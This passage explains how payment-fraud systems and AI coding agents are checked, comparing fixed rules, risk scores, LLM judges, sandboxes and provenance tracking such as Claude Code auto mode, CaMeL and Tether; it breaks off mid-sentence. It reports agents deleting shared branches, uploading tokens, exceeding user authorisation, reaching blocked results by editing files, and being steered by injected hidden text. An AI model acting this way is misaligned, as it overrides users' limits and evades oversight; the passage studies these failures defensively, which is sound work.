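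The finance department could adopt the same procedure for urgent payments. A senior manager would sign the exception with her key and state the reason, and the system would immediately alert a colleague, who would have to review it that day. The guarantee would change from "no payment goes to an unlisted account" to "no payment goes to an unlisted account without a named manager's signed decision". The new guarantee is weaker, but it still holds for every payment if only the manager can use her key, whereas clearance gives the company assurance only on average.

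Review after the fact is more likely to deter staff than thieves. A manager who expects a colleague to question her may reconsider, but a thief who has already deceived her won't care, and the money may be gone by the time the colleague reads the log. The company would therefore also need a limit on the amount. The AI agent should have no access to the exception, because the prospect of a review may not deter it, and the text it acts on may come from the thief.

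## How payment fraud systems combine rules and scores

A large card issuer makes the same kind of decision as the finance department millions of times a day, with only milliseconds for each payment, so it can't phone anyone first. Issuers and regulators have had to decide in advance which payments a fixed rule can deny, what a score may do, and when a good score justifies skipping a check. Their fraud figures also show where fraud moves once a check works.

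### One payment through five layers

Suppose someone buys headphones online for €180 with a credit card. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the controls such a payment passes through, based on a system that a payment company uses routinely.

The payment terminal, or the software that replaces it online, first queries the issuer's server about recorded facts: whether the card is active, how many attempts the customer has made, and whether the amount is within the balance and the spending limit. In a shop, the terminal can also check a chip card's PIN. The system denies any payment that fails one of these hard checks.

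Blocking rules come next. Investigators write them as if-then statements. A rule might deny every internet payment on an unsecured website. The rules have to run immediately, so they use only the few facts in the request and not the customer's history. They also have to raise very few false alarms, because a match denies the payment outright.

The issuer authorizes all remaining purchases, including the headphones, before they are scored. After authorization, the system adds the customer's history, such as her average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last few. Investigators also write scoring rules that assign numbers to certain combinations of these facts. For example, one rule gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after another on a different continent. Investigators choose the numbers themselves, so 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance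 of fraud. A trained model then estimates the probability of fraud from all the facts together. It can find patterns that no investigator has thought of, but investigators cannot interpret or edit it.

The most suspicious payments go to investigators, who phone the cardholders. If a cardholder denies making a purchase, the investigators block the card and check its other recent payments. The score can therefore limit further losses on a card, but it cannot override an earlier layer's denial of a payment, which acts as a veto.

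### Late and lopsided training data

The model learns from past payments labeled genuine or fraudulent. The quickest labels come from investigators' phone calls, but investigators can make only a few. In the data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent. Suppose an issuer handles a million payments a day, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its investigators can check 500. If 40% of those 500 are fraudulent, the issuer learns about 200 of the frauds that day and misses the other 1,800.

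The 500 labeled payments are a poor sample of the million. The odds of fraud among them are more than 300 times the odds among all payments, so a model trained only on them would give scores that are far too high. They are also the payments that the old model scored highest. A new model trained on them learns to separate frauds from honest payments that look like fraud, but learns little about ordinary purchases. If the old model gave a certain kind of fraud low scores, nobody phoned about it, and the new model has no examples of it.

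Labels for the rest arrive late. Some cardholders notice a strange charge and dispute it, perhaps weeks afterward. After a set period, such as a month, the issuer assumes that every undisputed payment was genuine. The issuer then has labels for nearly all payments, but the labels are old, and any fraud that nobody noticed is labeled genuine.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the late ones, and then combine their estimates:

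*P*(fraud) = *αP*(fraud, from recent labels) + (1 − *α*)*P*(fraud, from late labels).

The researchers set *α* to 0.5. If they had trained a single model on all the data, the late labels would have outweighed the recent ones. They tested the method on more than 75 million online payments and found it effective. A standard correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to the most typical examples, did not help.

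An issuer could also have investigators check some payments at random, just as the finance department could phone the suppliers behind a random sample of blocked requests. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this infeasible because each random call uses time that could have gone to checking a suspicious payment. Fraud is rare enough to support their view. In the example, 500 random calls would find one fraud on average, while 500 calls about payments the model picked would find 200. At ten random calls a day, investigators would find one fraud about every 50 days.

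The delay would matter less if thieves kept using the same methods. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that they invent new attacks and occasionally retry old ones to see whether the system still catches them, so a model that can no longer detect last year's fraud is also vulnerable. While the issuer waits for labels, it can watch for changes in the payments themselves. But according to research summarized in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), this works only if the new fraud changes what the payments look like. If thieves learn to imitate a customer's usual purchases, the issuer may find out only when customers complain.

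A practical reason to keep hand-written rules is that an investigator who learns of a new attack in the morning can write a rule against it that day, while the scoring model needs many labeled examples before retraining helps much.

### The chip and the fraud it displaced

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip instead produces a new code for each payment, called a cryptogram. The chip holds a secret key that never leaves it, and the issuer can derive the same key. For payment number *n*, the chip derives a fresh key *K*ₙ and computes

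*c* = MAC(*K*ₙ; amount, currency, date, *r*, *n*, …),

where *r* is an unpredictable number from the terminal. MAC stands for message authentication code, which works like a signature between two parties who share a key. The issuer repeats the calculation and declines the payment if its result differs from *c*. A thief who records *c* can't use it again, because the next payment has a different counter and a different *r*.

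A valid cryptogram proves that a chip with this card's key took part in a payment with these details, but not that the cardholder was there. The PIN is supposed to prevent the use of stolen cards, but in 2010 Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond of Cambridge University showed how to bypass it with a small device placed between the card and the terminal. The device sent the terminal a message that the PIN was correct, while the card received no PIN and proceeded as though the customer had signed a receipt. The terminal accepted any four digits, and the card still produced a genuine cryptogram.

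Britain moved to chip and PIN in the mid-2000s. The British card industry's annual figures give these losses on UK cards:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7 million | £169.8 million | £47.6 million |
| Payments without the card present (online, phone and mail) | £150.8 million | £328.4 million | £226.9 million |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first because British cards still had a magnetic stripe. Thieves copied it and used the duplicates in countries where terminals did not read chips. The cryptogram was still hard to forge, but it could not stop payments at terminals that did not check for one. Counterfeit losses then fell sharply, probably in part because chip terminals spread abroad.

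Fraud without the card present more than doubled by 2008. A thief could buy something online with only the numbers printed on the card, without using the chip. The United States later made a similar change. In October 2015, card networks began making shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud that a chip would have prevented. The Federal Reserve found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing in both countries, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Still, the chip protected against a smaller share of fraud as thieves moved to payments that didn't use it.

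### When a low score can skip a check

The European Union introduced strong customer authentication to combat remote fraud. The payer has to provide at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), authentication produces a single-use code. For remote payments, the code is tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. A thief who intercepts a code for €180 to an electronics shop can't use it to send €900 to himself.

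Authentication takes time, and some customers give up on a purchase when they have to find their phone. The regulation therefore lets providers skip it in certain cases, some of which are defined by fixed rules. For example, a remote payment of up to €30 needs no authentication, but the provider must limit such payments to a total of €100 or to five in a row since the last authentication. A similar limit would also stop a thief from sending the finance department one $99 invoice after another.

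Article 18 contains a different kind of exemption, which depends on a learned risk score. The provider has to combine the customer's past spending, the payment history, the locations and any abnormal pattern into a risk score for each payment. It can skip authentication only if its real-time analysis finds no warning sign, such as malware, an unusual device or a known fraud scenario. The amount must also be within a limit that depends on the provider's fraud rate:

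| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider whose fraud rate for remote card payments is 0.08% can therefore skip authentication for card payments up to €100 but not above. The maximum allowed fraud rate falls fast enough as payments get larger to keep the average loss small. At the maximum rate, the average loss on a card payment at the top of its band is 13 cents in the €100 band, 15 cents in the €250 band and 5 cents in the €500 band.

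The finance department in the earlier example lost its guarantee when it ran a check only on requests with high scores. Article 18 has the same effect because it exempts some remote payments from needing a code tied to their amount and payee. The provider can then promise only an average fraud rate, although the limit on each payment is still exact.

The average also covers more than the exempted payments. A provider divides the value of its fraudulent remote payments of one type by the value of all its remote payments of that type over 90 days, whether or not it authenticated them. Suppose it handles €100 million in card payments and authenticates €80 million of them, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, or €16,000, on those. An overall limit of 0.06% allows €60,000 of fraud, which leaves €44,000 for the €20 million it exempted. The exempted payments could then have a fraud rate of 0.22%, eleven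 times the rate for the authenticated ones.

If the fraud rate exceeds the maximum, the provider must report this to the authorities immediately, but it must stop using the exemption in that band only after two consecutive quarters over the limit. It can resume after one quarter back within the limit. An auditor must examine the model and the fraud rates at least once a year. The EU's payments directive adds a financial incentive, because a payer whose bank did not require authentication bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank that relied on the score therefore pays for the score's mistakes, at least at first, whereas a company selling an LLM judge usually does not pay for the judge's mistakes.

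It is hard to say how much authentication reduces fraud. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), it remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially card fraud. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) cites the authority's joint report with the European Central Bank, which found that card fraud was 17 times higher in certain cross-border payments. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) explains that losses were much higher outside the European Economic Area, where authentication is not required. But if authentication drives thieves to use stolen card numbers at foreign shops, it raises the foreign rate as well as lowering the European one, so the ratio exaggerates how much fraud it prevents.

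Another summary by the same law firm, *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, suggests that thieves may be exploiting the exemptions, because fraudulent card payments far outnumber other fraudulent payments. This is weak evidence, since people also make many small card payments. The regulation requires providers to record fraud separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption, which allows a more direct comparison. But that comparison can also mislead, because providers exempt only payments they already consider low-risk. A low fraud rate among exempted payments could mean that the score works well, rather than that authentication would have made no difference.

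The same report puts fraud at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, a hundredth of the 0.2% in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data. The figures differ because the first is a share of value and includes large bank transfers, while the second is a share of the number of online card purchases. A bank that used the wrong figure as its base rate could expect a hundred times too many or too few frauds.

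### When the account holder makes the payment

For most of the history of electronic banking, banks used only the account number to send a transfer. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the name the payer entered with the name on the payee's account before sending a transfer in euros. The Bank of Portugal's service ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

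The check would help with the invoice, because if a thief puts his own account number on a real supplier's invoice, the supplier's name will not match the account. The result comes from the records of the bank that holds the account, which the thief can't change by writing a better email. It is close to what the finance department most wanted to know, which is who controls the account.

However, the payer can go ahead after a mismatch, so the check works like the drug alerts that doctors can dismiss. A thief on the phone can tell the victim to expect the warning and give them a reason to ignore it. The thief can also avoid a mismatch by opening an account for a company with a plausible name and telling the victim to pay that company.

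Authentication also doesn't help if the real account holder has been deceived. She uses her own phone and fingerprint, and the code is tied to the amount and payee she agreed to, so every identity check correctly passes. In 2024, total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, and the European Banking Authority singled out the manipulation of payers as a growing problem. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfers, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

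The remaining evidence is circumstantial, such as a payee the customer has never paid before, an unusual amount, or a spending limit she raised ten minutes ago. A score can combine these facts, but people also make large first payments when they buy a car or hire a builder. These purchases are far more common than scams, so a bank that blocked all such payments would anger many customers.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would strengthen the requirements for monitoring transactions and link refunds to a bank's failure to monitor, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If a thief pretends to be the customer's bank, the bank would have to refund her unless it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence on her part. She would have to report the crime to the police, and the bank would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal.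 The refund rule wouldn't cover thieves who pose as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser.

The regulation also includes a hard check that doesn't require estimating whether the customer is being deceived. When a customer raises a spending limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit takes effect only after a delay, which is four hours by default. She can shorten or turn off the delay, but that change is also delayed. A thief who has persuaded her to raise the limit would have to keep her convinced for four hours, during which she might talk to someone else. A customer with an emergency has to wait as well.

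None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before autumn 2028. The name check would extend to all credit transfers six months later. Until the regulation applies, the 2018 rules on authentication and its exemptions remain in force.

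### Signed mandates for AI agents

An AI agent that shops for someone complicates both kinds of evidence. It may place an order at three in the morning from a data center in another country, which looks like the abnormal location and unusual device that Article 18 lists as warning signs. The person who must authenticate the payment may be asleep. Google and Visa have each published a protocol that uses digital signatures to replace some of the missing evidence.

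Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. If the user is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and the user then approves them with a key on her device. Like the EU's authentication code, this cart mandate covers a specific amount and payee. Changing the price or the goods afterward would invalidate the signatures.

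If the user will not be present, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It describes what she wants in ordinary words and can set limits, such as which shops or products are acceptable and when the permission expires. A further record, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. If the intent mandate does not specify a shop, the user has not agreed to a particular payee, so the mandate proves less than the European code, which must name one.

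Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, is mainly meant to help a shop's website distinguish a customer's agent from a bot that is testing stolen card numbers. The agent signs its request with a private key, and the shop verifies the signature with a public key from a directory that Visa maintains. The signature covers the address of the page, when the request was made and when it expires, and a number that the agent can use only once. A valid signature shows that a registered agent sent this request to this shop within the last few minutes. Much like the signed refund requests in Google's other design, it is evidence about the agent's identity, but it doesn't establish that the customer wanted the goods.

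The bank still needs a score under either protocol. A thief who has taken over a user's phone can sign a mandate with the user's key, and a scammer can persuade a user to sign one. The bank has to estimate how likely either is, using a model trained mostly on purchases people made themselves. At first, the model will have few disputed agent purchases to learn from, and those disputes will arrive late.

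Suppose a user signs an instruction for an AI agent to buy running shoes in her size for at most €120 by Friday. Software can check the signature, price and date exactly. It takes judgment to decide whether the shoes in the cart are what she meant, or to notice that hidden text on a shop's page has steered the agent to a poor pair at €119. In the hidden-text case, all the signatures would be valid and the payment would be within every limit. If she named the shop and model in her instruction, software could check those too, but she would have to do most of the shopping herself.

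## How the actions of AI agents are checked

Software can compare the few fixed fields in a payment request, such as the amount and payee, with records. A coding agent, however, can run almost any command on a programmer's computer, and a single command may delete a database or publish a password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses fixed rules and an LLM judge to decide which commands may run, and Anthropic has published error rates for the judge. Other developers have tried to write more of an agent's policy as hard checks, sometimes with mathematical proofs.

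### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and people who get many prompts stop paying close attention. Users could also turn the prompts off, which left nothing to stop an agent that misunderstood its task. In incidents logged by the company, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

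Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with three tiers of review. The first tier applies fixed rules. A built-in list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and users can add rules for particular commands. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review these later with version control, software that keeps a history of a project's changes. In the third tier, an LLM judge reviews everything else, including web requests, changes to files elsewhere and most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

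The judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, has more than twenty written rules about what to block. It must also decide whether the user authorized the action. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete every branch on a shared server whose name matched a pattern. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

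The judge works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same input again, this time reasoning before it answers, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

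### What the judge does not read

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the judge to a bad decision, for example if the agent wrote that the user had already approved a deletion or that the agent had created the files.

Anthropic also removes the results that tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages, from what the judge reads. This protects the judge against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text for an agent to follow. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, the judge doesn't read the file, but it does read the resulting command, which the user never asked for. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

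Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. When the judge also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The chosen design also has drawbacks. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123", the judge can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. The agent also still writes the commands, so it can influence the verdict by hiding what a command does.

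### Error rates by stage

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal use of Claude Code. It measured false negatives on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
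| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it works like clearance. It prevents about 810 false alarms in 10,000 harmless actions, but it also releases about five of the 52 overeager actions. Adding the review doesn't remove any guarantee, because the filter had none.

The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about nine missed actions in a sample of 52. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The judge may be worse at catching those.

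In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The extent of a user's permission isn't recorded anywhere, so the judge has to infer it from the conversation. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

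### People and the judge on the same commands

Careful human review may be rare, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the judge allowed, which gives the other two numbers here:

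| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. If either the tester or the judge could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the judge alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the judge blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the judge.

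Fatigue explains some of the testers' poor results. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much as doctors come to dismiss frequent drug alerts. Claude Code's users object more often when a question is less routine. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

The study is good evidence that people who approve dozens of prompts miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about a professional engineer who reviews a few important commands a day. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them, though they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of the judge's known misses involved unclear consent. The comparison covered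 only dangerous commands, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work from people who use auto mode.

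In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the judge works, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode.

### Recorded facts around the judge

In 2026 Anthropic added several features that give the judge better evidence or limit what it can approve. One tells the judge whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. Claude Code also uses git status to check for unsaved changes to the project before any command that could discard them, and gives the judge the result. These facts come from the system rather than from the agent's account of it. They improve the judge's estimates but don't guarantee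 a correct decision, because the judge could still weigh them badly.

Some of this context came from a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode. After the changes, the judge's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

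Anthropic also introduced "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to outsiders. In auto mode, the user can't authorize these actions. But hard denies aren't hard checks, because they still depend on the judge to classify an action as one of these.

A deny rule is closer to a hard check. Claude Code compares a command with a pattern in the user's settings and blocks any match, whatever the judge would have decided. If a user instead tells the agent in conversation not to upload anything, the judge treats this as a reason to block uploads, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises in its documentation, "For a hard guarantee, add a deny rule instead." The guarantee covers only commands that match the pattern, and Anthropic warns that in one mode the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't match.

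Allow rules can be dangerous because they let commands skip the judge. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode suspends these broad rules until the user leaves the mode, but it keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that lets the agent run a project's tests.

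Claude Code also blocks an action if the server that reviews it fails to return a verdict.

### Harm through exempt actions

None of this helps with actions that never reach the judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, so auto mode allowed them without review. When an agent lacked the usual command for cleaning up old resources, it often got the same result by editing the underlying files.

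In this test, the judge and the exemptions together missed far more harmful actions than the 17% Anthropic reported. The results don't contradict each other, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. But the test does show a gap in coverage. The exemption correctly identifies edits inside the project folder, but it is based on the assumption that these edits are harmless or easy to undo. An edit to a file that controls a live service can do damage before anyone reviews it.

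A sandbox instead limits what a program can reach, whichever tool or command the agent uses. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode appeared, the software developer Willison (2026) argued that agents should run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He doubted AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic. He also noted that auto mode's default rules allowed an agent to install the packages a project lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, the agent may install a version that an attacker has tampered with. He said the package LiteLLM had been attacked this way that same morning.

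The main argument for a sandbox is that it doesn't depend on predicting what a command will do. A judge's non-determinism is probably a lesser problem, since a judge that always gave the same wrong answer would be no safer. If a sandbox stops a malicious package from opening the password file or connecting to an unknown server, the package can't steal the passwords, however well its author has hidden its purpose. It can still damage anything the sandbox lets it change. Anthropic objects that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks needing network access break the isolation.

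The two methods can work together. In Claude Code's current sandbox, commands have no network access by default. The agent lists the servers a command needs, the judge reviews the list, and the sandbox opens connections only to those servers and only for that command. The judge may approve a bad server, but the sandbox still blocks any server that isn't on the list.

### How much of a policy software can check

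Claude Code needs a judge partly because its users can ask for almost anything. An agent with a narrower job can rely more on hard checks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how much symbolic guardrails can do. These are hard checks written in ordinary program code, such as a test that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The researchers then studied the requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of those, simple checks were enough, such as testing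 a request's details before carrying it out or asking for confirmation in a fixed form.

The 74% is not an estimate for agents in general. The airline and in-car policies were among the few that already stated verifiable rules, and a language model wrote the medical policy after the researchers asked it for such rules. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks.

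The remaining requirements included a neutral tone, a ban on invented information and any rule that depended on common sense. The airline's agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes, "I want my money back for the hotel."

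The researchers also ran the agents with and without the checks. In both conditions, the agents had the full written policy in their instructions.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
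| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations necessarily fell to zero with the checks, because the researchers counted only violations that the checks could detect. The effect on completed tasks is more informative, and it was statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents. GPT-5's gain in the airline test was only one task out of 50. Another version of the medical agent, with two general tools instead of eight specific ones, completed 64% of tasks without checks, which could differ from 67% only by chance.

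These results differ from Kang and colleagues' finding that a veto on irreversible actions cut task reward by more than half. Hong and colleagues think their checks helped because each one returned an error message identifying the rule the agent had broken, so the agent could correct its request. A veto based only on reversibility may leave the agent with no acceptable way to finish the task.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a less encouraging study of customer service agents. Enforcement stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. The survey calls this the "verifier tax". Checks that cover every route to a violation may avoid this problem, but that is untested, and the finding comes from a single study.

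### Tracking where data came from

Some rules depend on how the agent got its information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an agent influenced by an attacker can still send private data in a plausible message. Google DeepMind's CaMeL addresses this by tracking where data came from and checking that origin before each tool call.

CaMeL separates control flow, the steps an agent takes, from data flow, the information those steps use. A language model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. Text from emails and web pages can supply values to this program but can't add steps to it. If a finance department asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice, the program reads the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and requests the payment. A hidden instruction to email the payroll to a stranger has no effect, because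 the program has no step that sends email. Hidden text can still supply a false account number, but CaMeL records that the number came from an email, and the company can set a policy that blocks payment to any account whose number didn't come from the registry.

This guarantee has limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python make programs hard to analyze in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *Tether*'s developers, who built the policy engine with machine-checked proofs, add that such designs assume each tool's effects are known beforehand. A shell command may run a program whose effects can't be determined from the command itself.

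*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed. In one case, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of what changed. Given this report, the model blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to do each task.

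### How Tether works

Tether also runs each command in isolation first, but it uses fixed rules instead of a model to decide whether to keep the result. The command works on a disposable layer over the computer's files, so its changes don't affect the originals. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write files and use the network. It holds outgoing network requests until it has checked that the rules allow them. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

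Every file has a confidentiality label: public, internal, sensitive or secret. Let σ(*f*) be the label of file *f*, and let *T* be the highest label of anything the agent has read. In simplified form, the rules are:

- reading *f* changes *T* to max(*T*, σ(*f*));
- copying *f* to *g* changes σ(*g*) to σ(*f*);
- uploading *f* to an outside server requires max(*T*, σ(*f*)) to be public, unless the server is on an approved list.

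Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, overwrites the report with a sensitive list of the company's servers, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file is now labeled sensitive. A rule that examined only the command's text would have to treat both uploads the same way. The label follows the data however many times it is copied.

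Tether can't always determine which data a program used. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first, even if the program only counted the first file's lines. This produces some false alarms but avoids missing real transfers.

The developers proved seven invariants, including that secret data never leaves the local network and that no data goes to a blocklisted server. They also proved that once a required policy denies an action, no other rule can allow it. But all the proofs assume that Tether correctly translates system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload", which the developers could test but not prove. They had an AI agent try to get past the system on ten tasks, and fixed the gaps it found. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

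*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies machine-checked policies to agents that issue refunds or change customers' orders. It compares each proposed action with trusted evidence about the current state and earlier steps. If an action is denied, the model can correct it, or the system can repair it and prove that the new version complies with the policies.

### What Tether costs

The developers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with an open-source version of auto mode, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

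| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line didn't reveal what the script would do. It also applied the written policy inconsistently, sometimes allowing connections to servers that weren't on the approved list.

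Tether's 100% applies only to runs in which it could trace every action. Of the other runs that the developers could replay, between 22% and 28%, depending on the benchmark, required someone or something to understand the content, for example to notice malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. In many of the rest, the agent used databases or background processes, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet analyze. The developers also used benchmark runs to refine their policy, so Tether might make more errors on new kinds of work.

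The evaluation doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would complete under Tether, because an agent in a replay can't respond to a block by trying something else, as Hong and colleagues' agents did. The closest figure is the share of harmless runs that Tether blocked, which was 2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and 7 involved servers the task hadn't mentioned. A user might want to know about those 57. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer, after which Tether treated the agent as having read the secret ones.

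If 1 in 1,000 runs were harmful, only about 2% of Tether's blocks would be correct. Tether's guarantee would still hold, but users would be strongly tempted to loosen the policy.

### From written policy to formal rules

Neither a monitor nor a proof can establish that a formal rule means what the company intended. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better. The survey also rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low.

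Mistranslations are dangerous because they are hard to notice. A rule with a grammatical error won't run, so someone will fix it, but a rule with the wrong meaning can run for years. Suppose the finance department's policy says that two managers must approve any payment above $10,000. A model might translate this as:

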